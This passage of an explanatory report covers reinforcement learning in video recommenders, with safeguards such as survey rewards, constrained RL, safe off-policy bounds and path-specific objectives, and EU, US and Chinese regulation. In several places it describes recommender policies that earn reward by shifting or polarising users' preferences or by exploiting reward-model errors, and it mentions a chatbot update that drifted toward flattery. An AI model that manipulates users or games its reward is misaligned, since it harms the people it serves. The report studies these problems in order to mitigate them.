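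None of these studies separates the effects of RL from those of other engagement-based ranking methods. Outsiders, including researchers who use automated accounts, can see which video appeared but not which component led to it. If YouTube's REINFORCE policy nominated a video, another candidate generator may have nominated it too, and the ranker still determined whether it appeared.

Comparing recommendations before and after an RL launch would not isolate RL's effect, because companies change many things at once. In January 2019, YouTube began to reduce recommendations of borderline videos, at most two years after it had launched its RL system. A fall in extreme recommendations during that period could hide an increase caused by RL. RL's role in TikTok's recommendations is also unclear. ByteDance has described using RL for notifications on Douyin, but this doesn't show whether RL selected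 the videos in Amnesty's tests.

A company could at least log which generators supplied each video and share the records with researchers. To measure the effect of one generator, it would also have to switch that generator off for some users, since other generators might supply the same videos anyway.

### An experiment that would isolate the horizon

The most informative experiment would vary only how far ahead the system optimizes. YouTube's test of SlateQ came close, but it lasted three weeks and its reported results cover only engagement.

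A fuller experiment would randomly assign users to three policies with the same videos, network and reward, such as minutes watched. The first policy would count reward only from the user's next response, the second from the rest of the session, and the third from several weeks. Each would train only on its own group's data, because a shared log would mix their effects. The experiment would run for at least six months, since Kuaishou's gains from rewarding return visits grew fastest after 80 days.

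Researchers would survey all three groups outside the app before, during and after the experiment, including people who had stopped using the app. They would ask about wellbeing, political views and whether people used the app as much as they intended. To detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between two groups with 80% power, they would need about 39,000 answers from each. That is far more than the X experiment had, but a small number for a platform with a billion users.

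To test for changes in preferences, the app would occasionally show everyone videos drawn at random from the same pool, as Kuaishou did for KuaiRand. If the groups responded similarly to these videos at first but gradually diverged, the policies would have changed what people wanted to watch. Within each policy, the app could also give a random group of users a fixed daily time limit, which would help separate the effect of the videos from the effect of watching more of them.

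## Which safeguards have been built, and do they work?

Nobody has published an experiment like that, so engineers have had to design safeguards without knowing how strongly a policy changes its users. Several safeguards improve the metric they target. In live tests, rankers trained on user surveys reduced reported dissatisfaction, and a constrained RL policy raised watch time without reducing shares. Methods with formal guarantees have mostly been tested on previously collected data, and the guarantees cover a metric the platform chooses, which seldom measures harm.

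### Surveys in the reward

A platform can ask people what they value if their behaviour is a poor guide to it. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the player, and users can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, the question appears on about 0.5% of video views and people respond to fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

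Mixed in with billions of clicks, so few answers would barely affect training. Kuaishou's engineers gave them a separate set of parameters, which behavioural data cannot overwrite. An extra training term then pushes the main ranker to place videos that people called satisfying above those they called dissatisfying. The seven-day live test mentioned earlier covered two parts of the platform:

| Metric | First part | Second part |
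|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Time in app | +0.401% | +0.344% |

The same question provided both the training signal and the measure of success, so the test can't show whether people were better off in ways the question misses. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, and it covers only that video, so a person could be satisfied with each of 40 videos and still regret spending the evening on them.

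TikTok also surveys users about harmful content. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes one survey on whether users liked a video and another on whether it was suitable for the platform. Users who answer "no" or "only for 18+" to the second then choose a reason, such as sexual, hateful or violent content. A model predicts each answer for every user and video, and the ranker adds the weighted predictions to its other scores.

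After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate by 2.06%. These are relative changes, so for every 100 reports before the launch, there were about 98 afterwards. Reports and dislikes are useful checks because they come from people who may never have answered a survey.

Surveys can also be part of an RL reward. Christakopoulou's *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* describes a system with two networks that learn together. One predicts how satisfied users would say they were with each item they consumed, and the other is a REINFORCE policy whose reward includes that prediction. The paper reports promising results from live experiments on a large platform. The predictions fill in missing survey answers, but as with any reward model, the policy can exploit their errors.

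### Who answers the survey

People who answer surveys differ from those who don't. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a response rate of about 0.6% for one survey inside a product. Response rates and answers varied between groups of users, and the sampling favoured active users. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found that people who left no rating after using a customer chat service probably had worse experiences than those who left one.

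TikTok corrects for this with a second model, which predicts the probability that a person will answer. Training then weights each answer by one divided by that probability. Suppose 1,000 keen users and 1,000 reluctant ones receive a survey:

| Group | Response rate | Answers | Unhappy answers | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 4% | 40 | 4 | 25 |
| Reluctant | 1% | 10 | 4 | 100 |

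In the raw answers, 8 people in 50, or 16%, are unhappy. The weighted figure is (4 × 25 + 4 × 100)/2,000, or 25%, which is correct if the respondents in each group are typical of that group.

In a live test, the corrected model reduced the share of answers that called a video inappropriate by 3.53%. Its predictions improved most among the quarter of users least likely to answer, where they had been weak. For this group, it rated a disliked video as more likely to be disliked than another video 86% of the time, compared with 71% before the correction. But this accuracy figure comes from the few reluctant users who did answer. If unhappy people stay silent more often than otherwise similar happy people, the weights won't correct for it. The weights also can't represent people who have left the app. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some users may answer at random.

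Negative feedback doesn't require a survey, but people rarely give it. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, analysed how people used Kuaishou's "do not recommend" and "report" buttons in the KuaiRand data. About 29% of users pressed at least one of the buttons during the month, and 60% of those users flagged at most one video in every 1,000 they saw. People watched a similar proportion of a video whether or not they flagged it, so viewing time would not have revealed which videos they objected to.

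Replacing clicks with a longer-term measure such as return visits, as Kuaishou did, discourages misleading headlines but can't distinguish satisfaction from habit.

### Floors on other metrics

A weighted reward allows enough watch time to compensate for any amount of harm. Constrained RL is meant to prevent this by maximising one quantity while keeping others above fixed levels:

maximise E[V₁] subject to E[Vᵢ] ≥ Cᵢ for i = 2, …, m

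V₁ is the expected discounted total of the main reward, such as watch time. Each other Vᵢ is the corresponding total for another response, such as shares, and Cᵢ is the minimum allowed value of Vᵢ.

Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) applied this idea at Kuaishou in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*. Watch time is recorded for every view, while shares and comments are rare, so a single model of total reward learns mostly about watch time. They therefore trained a separate critic for each kind of response. They also avoided searching for the right penalty for each floor, because that search would have required many slow training runs.

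Their method first trains a policy, π₂, to produce as many interactions as possible. It then trains the main policy to increase watch time while staying close to π₂. With one auxiliary policy, the ideal solution is:

π(a|s) ∝ π₂(a|s) × exp(A/λ)

Here A is the advantage of a choice, meaning how much more watch time it should bring than usual, and λ sets the strength of the constraint. Suppose π₂ shows one video 70% of the time and a second video 30% of the time, and their advantages are 0 and 1. The new policy shows the second video 34% of the time with λ = 5, 54% with λ = 1, and 76% with λ = 0.5.

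Kuaishou tested the method against its supervised ranker. The researchers trained the models for a couple of days, then froze them and measured the results within one day.

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of watch time and interactions | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
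| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method beat the weighted sum on every metric, and Kuaishou launched it fully. But it does not enforce the minimums in the original problem. It stays close to a policy that earns many interactions, which usually protects them. Comments still fell, though by less than the 1% that Cai and colleagues consider significant.

All three live constraints concern engagement. Someone who shares a false story or comments in anger helps to satisfy them. The paper comes closer to constraining harm in its offline test on KuaiRand, where one of the auxiliary responses is "hate", a button that people pressed on about one view in 2,100. Compared with a model that imitated the logged recommendations, the estimated changes were:

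| Method | Watch time | "Hate" responses |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +1.7% | +28.1% |
| Two-stage method | +2.2% | −18.8% |
| Method seeking a balance among all responses | −7.4% | −57.0% |

The weighted sum made results worse on "hate", the rarest signal, because the more common signals dominated the sum. These estimates are uncertain because the log contains so few "hate" responses, and the live test did not include that signal.

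None of the deployed RL systems described earlier has a published hard limit on harm to users. LinkedIn, Douyin and OneRec instead reduce the reward for certain outcomes, such as sending many notifications. TikTok predicts how users would answer survey questions about sexual and violent content, but these predictions are terms in a weighted score, so high enough predicted engagement can outweigh them.

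### What "safe" means in off-policy learning

Researchers who write about "safe" recommenders usually mean something narrower than protecting users. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, calls a new ranking policy safe if it performs at least as well as the one in production. A policy that matched the current system's click rate by showing more upsetting material would meet this definition.

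The definition addresses the risk that a policy trained on a small log can look good by chance. YouTube's cap on importance weights reduces this risk but does not guarantee a minimum level of performance. Other methods compute a pessimistic estimate of a policy's performance and require that it exceed a floor. An earlier paper, *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020), used such estimates to decide when to deploy a new model.

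Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, build the check into training. Their method, Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient, adjusts the policy on one half of the log and computes this lower bound on the other:

lower bound = m − √(2Lv/(n−1)) − 7τL/(3(n−1))

The estimate m is the average of the weighted rewards, v is their variance, n is the number of records and τ is the cap on importance weights. L is ln(2/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of error. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. If the bound falls below the floor, training moves the policy back towards logged choices that earned a reward.

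Suppose the old policy has a click rate of 9.5% and the floor is 95% of that, or about 9.0%. A new policy has an estimated click rate of 10%, with v = 0.5, τ = 20 and δ = 5%. The new policy passes with 100,000 records, where the lower bound is 9.2%, but fails with 10,000, where the bound is 6.4%.

New items are harder to handle because the log has no responses to them. The bound in effect assigns zero reward to any probability the policy gives them. In a simulation based on film ratings, with 800 old films and 200 new ones, the method never fell below the floor but hardly ever chose a new film.

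Kiyohara and colleagues therefore proposed deploying a series of policies and applying the floor to their average. If the floor is 95 and the first policy scores 105, the second needs to score only 85. This leaves room for exploration, but the people who receive the second policy may get much worse recommendations than those who received the first.

They tested this on a dataset of Wikipedia documents, treating 8,000 document labels as old items and 2,000 as new ones. These are the results when the old policy was already close to the best possible:

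| Method | Runs below the floor | Reward relative to old policy | Choices that were new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 30 of 30 | 0.563 | 13.1% |
| Old policy 95% of the time, random new items 5% | 0 of 30 | 0.978 | 5.0% |
| Safe method, one deployment | 0 of 30 | 1.038 | 1.1% |
| Safe method, five deployments | 2 of 30 | 0.968 | 2.4% |

The unconstrained policy lost almost half the reward, which is good evidence that the check is useful. But simply showing random new items 5% of the time explored more of them than either safe method did, and it can't lose more than 5% of the old policy's reward even if every new item gets no reward. The safe methods explored more than this rule only when the old policy was worse. Neither experiment involved real users.

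Guarantees for ranked lists need a further assumption about how people click, because engineers have to estimate how much attention each position gets before they can infer which items were relevant. Gupta first derives a lower bound that depends on such a click model, so the guarantee fails if real users behave differently. His second method, proximal ranking policy optimisation, removes the incentive to move too far from the current ranking, which limits the possible loss however users behave. A tighter limit gives more protection but also preserves more of the current system's faults.

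### A cap on unwanted recommendations

De Toni and colleagues chose a different quantity to guarantee: the share of recommended videos that people flag as unwanted. Their method, conformal risk control, filters the output of an existing recommender and requires no retraining. It removes videos that score below a threshold λ, which it sets using records held back from training. The threshold is the lowest one for which:

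[n/(n+1)] × R(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

R(λ) is the average share of flagged videos in the held-out data, n is the number of held-out cases, and α is the limit. With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, the share in the held-out data must be no more than about 0.9%. The small margin allows for the possibility that this share is low by chance. If future cases resemble the held-out ones, the expected share of flagged videos stays within the limit.

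Filtering can leave too few videos to fill the page, so the method fills the gaps with videos the person has already seen and not flagged. But people sometimes flag a video only on a second viewing, and the cap failed when the researchers allowed any unflagged video as a replacement. It held once they required the person to have watched some of the video the first time.

On the KuaiRand data, the method met or exceeded its target reduction with all four scoring models. Ranking quality fell as the target became stricter, though replacing videos preserved more of it than removing them did. Removing all unwanted content required removing or replacing every new recommendation, which would leave a person with only repeats.

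This guarantee is closer to users' interests than a floor on clicks, but it holds only on average across all users. The threshold depends heavily on people who flag a lot, so those who flag little lose more videos than their own feedback justifies. The method assumes that what people find unwanted doesn't change, and it can't count harmful material that people want to see or don't flag. The researchers tested it only offline, on data from 5,657 users of one platform.

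### Removing the reward for changing people

The safeguards above don't stop a long-horizon policy from earning reward by changing its users. Shortening the horizon weakens the incentive to change users, but it also removes a reason to avoid clickbait, and selection among short-horizon learners can bring the incentive back.

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a more targeted remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Designers mark part of the environment, such as a user's political opinions, as "delicate". Training then rewards the policy for its effects on engagement, except those that pass through the delicate part. In the causal diagram described earlier, the policy gets credit for a click on a recommended article, but not for later clicks that occur because the article changed the person's interests.

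In the earlier example of the polarised user, showing six opposing items and then 24 aligned ones earned 17.6 expected clicks. A path-specific objective calculates the total as if the user's click rate on aligned items had stayed at 40%, which gives 0.6 + 9.6 = 10.2 clicks. Showing 30 aligned items instead gives 12, so the policy no longer gains from polarising the user.

The policy may still change people by accident. This objective does not discourage such changes, unlike the penalty on preference shifts proposed by Carroll and colleagues. It also removes credit for welcome changes, such as helping someone discover jazz, unless designers leave musical taste out of the delicate part. Designers have to decide how that part would have developed without the policy's influence, which raises the same problem of choosing a baseline.

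The largest obstacle is that a company needs a causal model of how its recommendations change opinions before it can remove the clicks that came from those changes. If the model is wrong, some of the reward for changing opinions remains. No platform appears to have published a live test of a path-specific objective.

### Holdout groups

Some companies have measured slow effects with a holdout group, the randomly chosen users who stay on an older system after a launch.

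Twitter kept a control group when it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, leaving about 1% of users with a chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used this group in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022). In six of the seven countries they studied, ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the left. The study measured how far politicians' posts spread, but not whether readers' opinions changed.

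TikTok reported that an improved version of its survey model increased long-term retention by 0.01% in what it calls long-term reversal experiments. This suggests that reducing unwelcome videos did not drive people away, but retention alone doesn't show that wellbeing improved.

*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a test by Google's search advertising team. The team showed two groups of users different numbers of advertisements for a long period, then gave both groups the same treatment. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned, such as to ignore advertisements. The team used the results to halve the number of advertisements on mobile searches, which is evidence that a large company can measure such changes in its users and act on them. The same kind of test could show whether a recommender has changed its users, although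 Google applied it to advertising and measured clicks.

A holdout requires engineers to maintain the old system and leaves some users without improvements for months. Like any live test, it also detects only effects that the company measures.

### User controls and Reward Reports

Buttons that reject a recommendation let people object without waiting for a survey, but they work only if the system acts on the feedback. In the KuaiRand data from Kuaishou, about 8% of the users who gave negative feedback saw a video again after flagging it, and some of them flagged it again.

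Mozilla tested YouTube's buttons for rejecting recommendations with 22,722 volunteers for *Does This Button Work?* (2022). It compared the recommendations people received after rejecting a video with those of a control group whose rejections never reached YouTube. The most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented 11%. YouTube replied that it deliberately doesn't let its controls block entire topics, because that could create echo chambers.

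Documentation can make the choices behind a recommendation easier to examine, though it can't change the recommendation directly. Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed a format in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In a Reward Report, designers state what a system optimises, why they chose that objective, how they expect it to affect people and what they will monitor. They update the report whenever the reward or the system's behaviour changes, because a description written at launch soon becomes outdated if the system keeps learning.

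Such a report on YouTube's 2019 systems would have covered details that the published papers leave out, such as the reward formula. A report on the GPT-4o update would have recorded the new reward based on user ratings and could have prompted OpenAI to define a test for flattery in advance.

The proposal came with sample reports for systems including Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot and the MovieLens film recommender. No major platform appears to have published such a report for its own feed. X has released weights and code, but these don't show why engineers chose the weights or what effects they found. A company that writes its own report decides what to disclose, so outsiders would need access to the underlying tests to check the report.

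## What do regulators and courts demand of these systems?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives regulators and some researchers a right to part of the information a Reward Report would contain, though no law requires a platform to publish one. The DSA's strictest duties fall on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. These duties apply whether a feed uses RL or supervised ranking. China has had rules specifically for recommendation algorithms since 2022. In the United States, the pressure on platforms comes from lawsuits and state laws.

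### What the Digital Services Act requires

Six articles of the Act bear directly on recommenders:

- Article 27 requires platforms, apart from small ones, to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why.
- Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.
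- Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks every year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to minors, elections and mental wellbeing.
- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include changing the recommender.
- Article 37 requires them to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance.
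- Article 40 requires them to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommenders to regulators who ask, and to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks.

Article 28 adds a duty to protect minors on all but the smallest platforms. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on this duty include adapting recommenders to reduce children's exposure to harmful content (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

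The feed without profiling protects people less than it may seem to. Yahoo's non-personalised bandits chose stories to maximise clicks without using any information about the visitor, so a similar system could satisfy Article 38. The feed also helps only people who switch to it, perhaps after years with the ranked feed. In the experiment on X, people who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable shift in their political views.

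The yearly assessment is also poorly suited to systems that retrain every day. A platform could run hundreds of models between two assessments without launching anything it would call a new feature.

### The case against TikTok

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. BetaNews' *TikTok under investigation for failing to protect minors* (2024) reports that the proceedings covered addictive design and "rabbit holes", the protection of minors, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission issued preliminary findings on researcher access in October 2025 and closed the advertising part in December 2025, after TikTok made binding commitments.

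Three more sets of preliminary findings followed in 2026. On February 6, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system" as addictive features. The Commission argued that constantly supplying new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and can lead to compulsive use. It also said TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok's screen-time tools did not seem effective to the Commission because users can easily dismiss them.

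The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender, but did not specify in its summary how the recommender should change. TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform", according to The Journal's *EU tells TikTok it needs to change 'addictive' design*.

In its preliminary findings of July 24 (*Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026), the European Commission objects that public accounts can expose minors' videos to anyone and that the For You feed can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. The Commission wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos to others through that feed. This would restrict which videos the recommender can choose from, without changing how it ranks the rest.

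On November 6, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* described a feed that recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor did enough to reduce it. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, in the Commission's view TikTok's measures to diversify the feed do not sufficiently reduce repetition, and the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit request to see less of something.

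The European Commission proposed that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time in its recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. According to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that users have direct control over what they see.

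These findings are all preliminary. TikTok can examine the file and reply, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. If the Commission then confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In July 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may also break the law, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

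### Is viewing time the right thing to remove?

Other evidence supports the Commission's objection to viewing time. Kuaishou's users watched about as much of the videos they flagged as of the videos they didn't flag, so viewing time would not have shown which ones they objected to. Amnesty's test accounts also ended up with feeds dominated by mental-health videos, mainly because they watched and rewatched such videos.

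YouTube replaced clicks with viewing time because clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails. Removing viewing time from TikTok's ranker would leave it with much less information. By Narayanan's estimates, someone who sees 340 videos in an hour engages with only about 17. The ranker would have to rely more on likes, comments and shares, and Facebook's experience suggests that rewarding comments and reshares can favour angry posts. The Commission's call for regular testing is therefore as important as the change of signal.

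Such tests need a good measure of repetition. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined TikTok's 2025 risk report to the Commission. TikTok uses "dispersion models" to avoid showing a series of similar videos that break no rule individually but may be harmful in quantity. It does not state in the report how much repetition it tolerates. TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, and supports the lower rating partly with figures on its removal of rule-breaking videos. Isola points out that those figures do not measure dispersion, which applies to videos that TikTok allows.

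She proposes judging the safeguards by how often, and for how long, people receive harmful sequences. Both are necessary because a feed that inserted one cooking clip after every four sad videos would never show five sad ones in a row, but 80% of its videos would still be sad.

### Two EU proposals

Two proposed laws would turn some of these demands into general rules. The European Commission adopted its proposal for one of them, the KIDS Act, on September 17, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act*, it would set defaults for recommenders that minors use, limit infinite scroll, and require the largest platforms to prove compliance through independent audits.

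The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on November 11, covers adults too. It would let people switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that several members of the European Parliament consider an off switch too weak, and that the Social Democratic group wants non-personalised recommendations as the default. The Commission has criticised TikTok's screen-time tools as easy to dismiss, which gives their view some support.

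EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on both proposals, so neither is law yet.

### The Los Angeles verdict

American law gives regulators less access to a platform's design, but a lawsuit can put that design before a jury. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman identified in court as KGM. She said she became addicted to social media as a child and that it worsened her mental health problems. The jury found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports $3 million in compensatory damages and another $3 million in punitive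 damages.

The case depended on the difference between design and content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* also lists recommendations and notifications.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta and Google's request for a new trial on June 9. According to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, she held that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and noted that the court had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. She found substantial evidence that the plaintiff was "harmed by the design features of Instagram, regardless of any of the content". Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google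 said YouTube would appeal too.

This reasoning is easier to apply to infinite scroll than to a recommender, which affects people mainly through the content it selects. A jury that must ignore content can consider whether recommendations kept a teenager on the app for hours, but it can hardly consider whether most of them were about dieting. The Commission's November findings concern this second kind of harm.

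A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, but Legal Reader counts more than 3,300 similar claims pending in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court. If all 5,700 led to awards of $6 million each, the total would be about $34 billion. This is a crude upper-end illustration, since the claims differ widely and many may fail. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case about children's safety. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

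### State laws on feeds for minors

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for people under 18 unless a parent consents. The definitions cover feeds that select or order posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. They therefore apply equally whether the feed uses a supervised ranker, a bandit or an RL policy.

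New York's restriction takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules, and she published a draft in September 2025. That month, a federal appeals court left most of California's law in place while a challenge by the industry group NetChoice continued. Engadget reports that Google, Meta and TikTok sued California in November 2026 over a law that bars under-16s from potentially "addictive features".

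Companies challenge such laws mainly under the First Amendment, arguing that selecting posts is a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated some content moderation as protected expression, but expressly declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online. How a feed is trained could therefore matter in court, because a ranker that only maximises predicted viewing looks more like those feeds than one that applies editorial standards does.

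### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China's Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendations took effect on March 1, 2022. They prohibit companies from setting up algorithmic models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Companies must offer users an option that does not target their personal characteristics, or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. They must also let users select or delete the tags used to describe them. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities, stating the type of algorithm and submitting a self-assessment.

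The ban on addictive models comes closer to regulating a system's objective than anything in the DSA, but it does not define addiction or specify any prohibited rewards. Since the ban took effect, Kuaishou has published a system that rewards quicker return visits, and ByteDance has published one that rewards days on which people become active on Douyin. Neither company seems to think the ban prohibits such rewards in themselves.

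### Three questions that none of these rules asks

None of these laws requires a company to state its reward, its horizon or its exploration policy. Article 27 comes close by requiring platforms to disclose their main parameters, but a platform can list viewing time, likes and follows without revealing what it trains the system to maximise. Regulators could ask for the reward, horizon and exploration policy under Article 40, since all three are part of a recommender's design and logic.

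The reward would show which user behaviour the system is trained to encourage. The Commission treats frequent opening of an app as a possible sign of compulsive use, while Kuaishou trained its ranking to shorten the time between visits. A regulator that found a similar term in another platform's reward would know that the system was optimising something close to the regulator's own indicator of harm. It would also learn whether complaints reduce the reward, and by how much.

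The Commission proposes that TikTok stop using viewing time, and knowing the reward would also show what TikTok would have to change to do so. Viewing time can be part of the history given to a model as input, one of the responses the model predicts, or the reward that trains it. If TikTok removed it only from the history, a policy rewarded for minutes watched would still learn to choose videos that keep people watching.

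Two systems that both maximise minutes watched and list the same main parameters can still choose different videos if their horizons differ, as in the two-video example in the first section. A regulator that knew the horizon could also judge whether a company's tests were long enough, since a one-week test reveals little about a policy trained to increase visits over several weeks.

The exploration policy describes how often the system tries something other than its best guess, and on whom. A regulator could use it to check whether children receive experimental recommendations and whether the pool of videos for those experiments excludes unsuitable ones. The regulator could also use it to judge the common defence that a feed merely gives people what they want. If a system shows a person only sad videos, its log is no evidence that the person would have rejected the alternatives. If the platform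 varies its choices and records their probabilities, auditors can use importance weights to estimate how people would respond to a different ranker, at least over short sequences.

For many feeds, a company answering truthfully would say that the objective is a weighted sum of predicted responses, the horizon is one response, and there is almost no exploration. These answers would still be useful because they would direct attention to the weights instead of long-term planning. A regulator should also ask which metrics the company uses to decide whether to launch a new version, because repeatedly selecting versions could favour those that influence users, even when the horizon is short.
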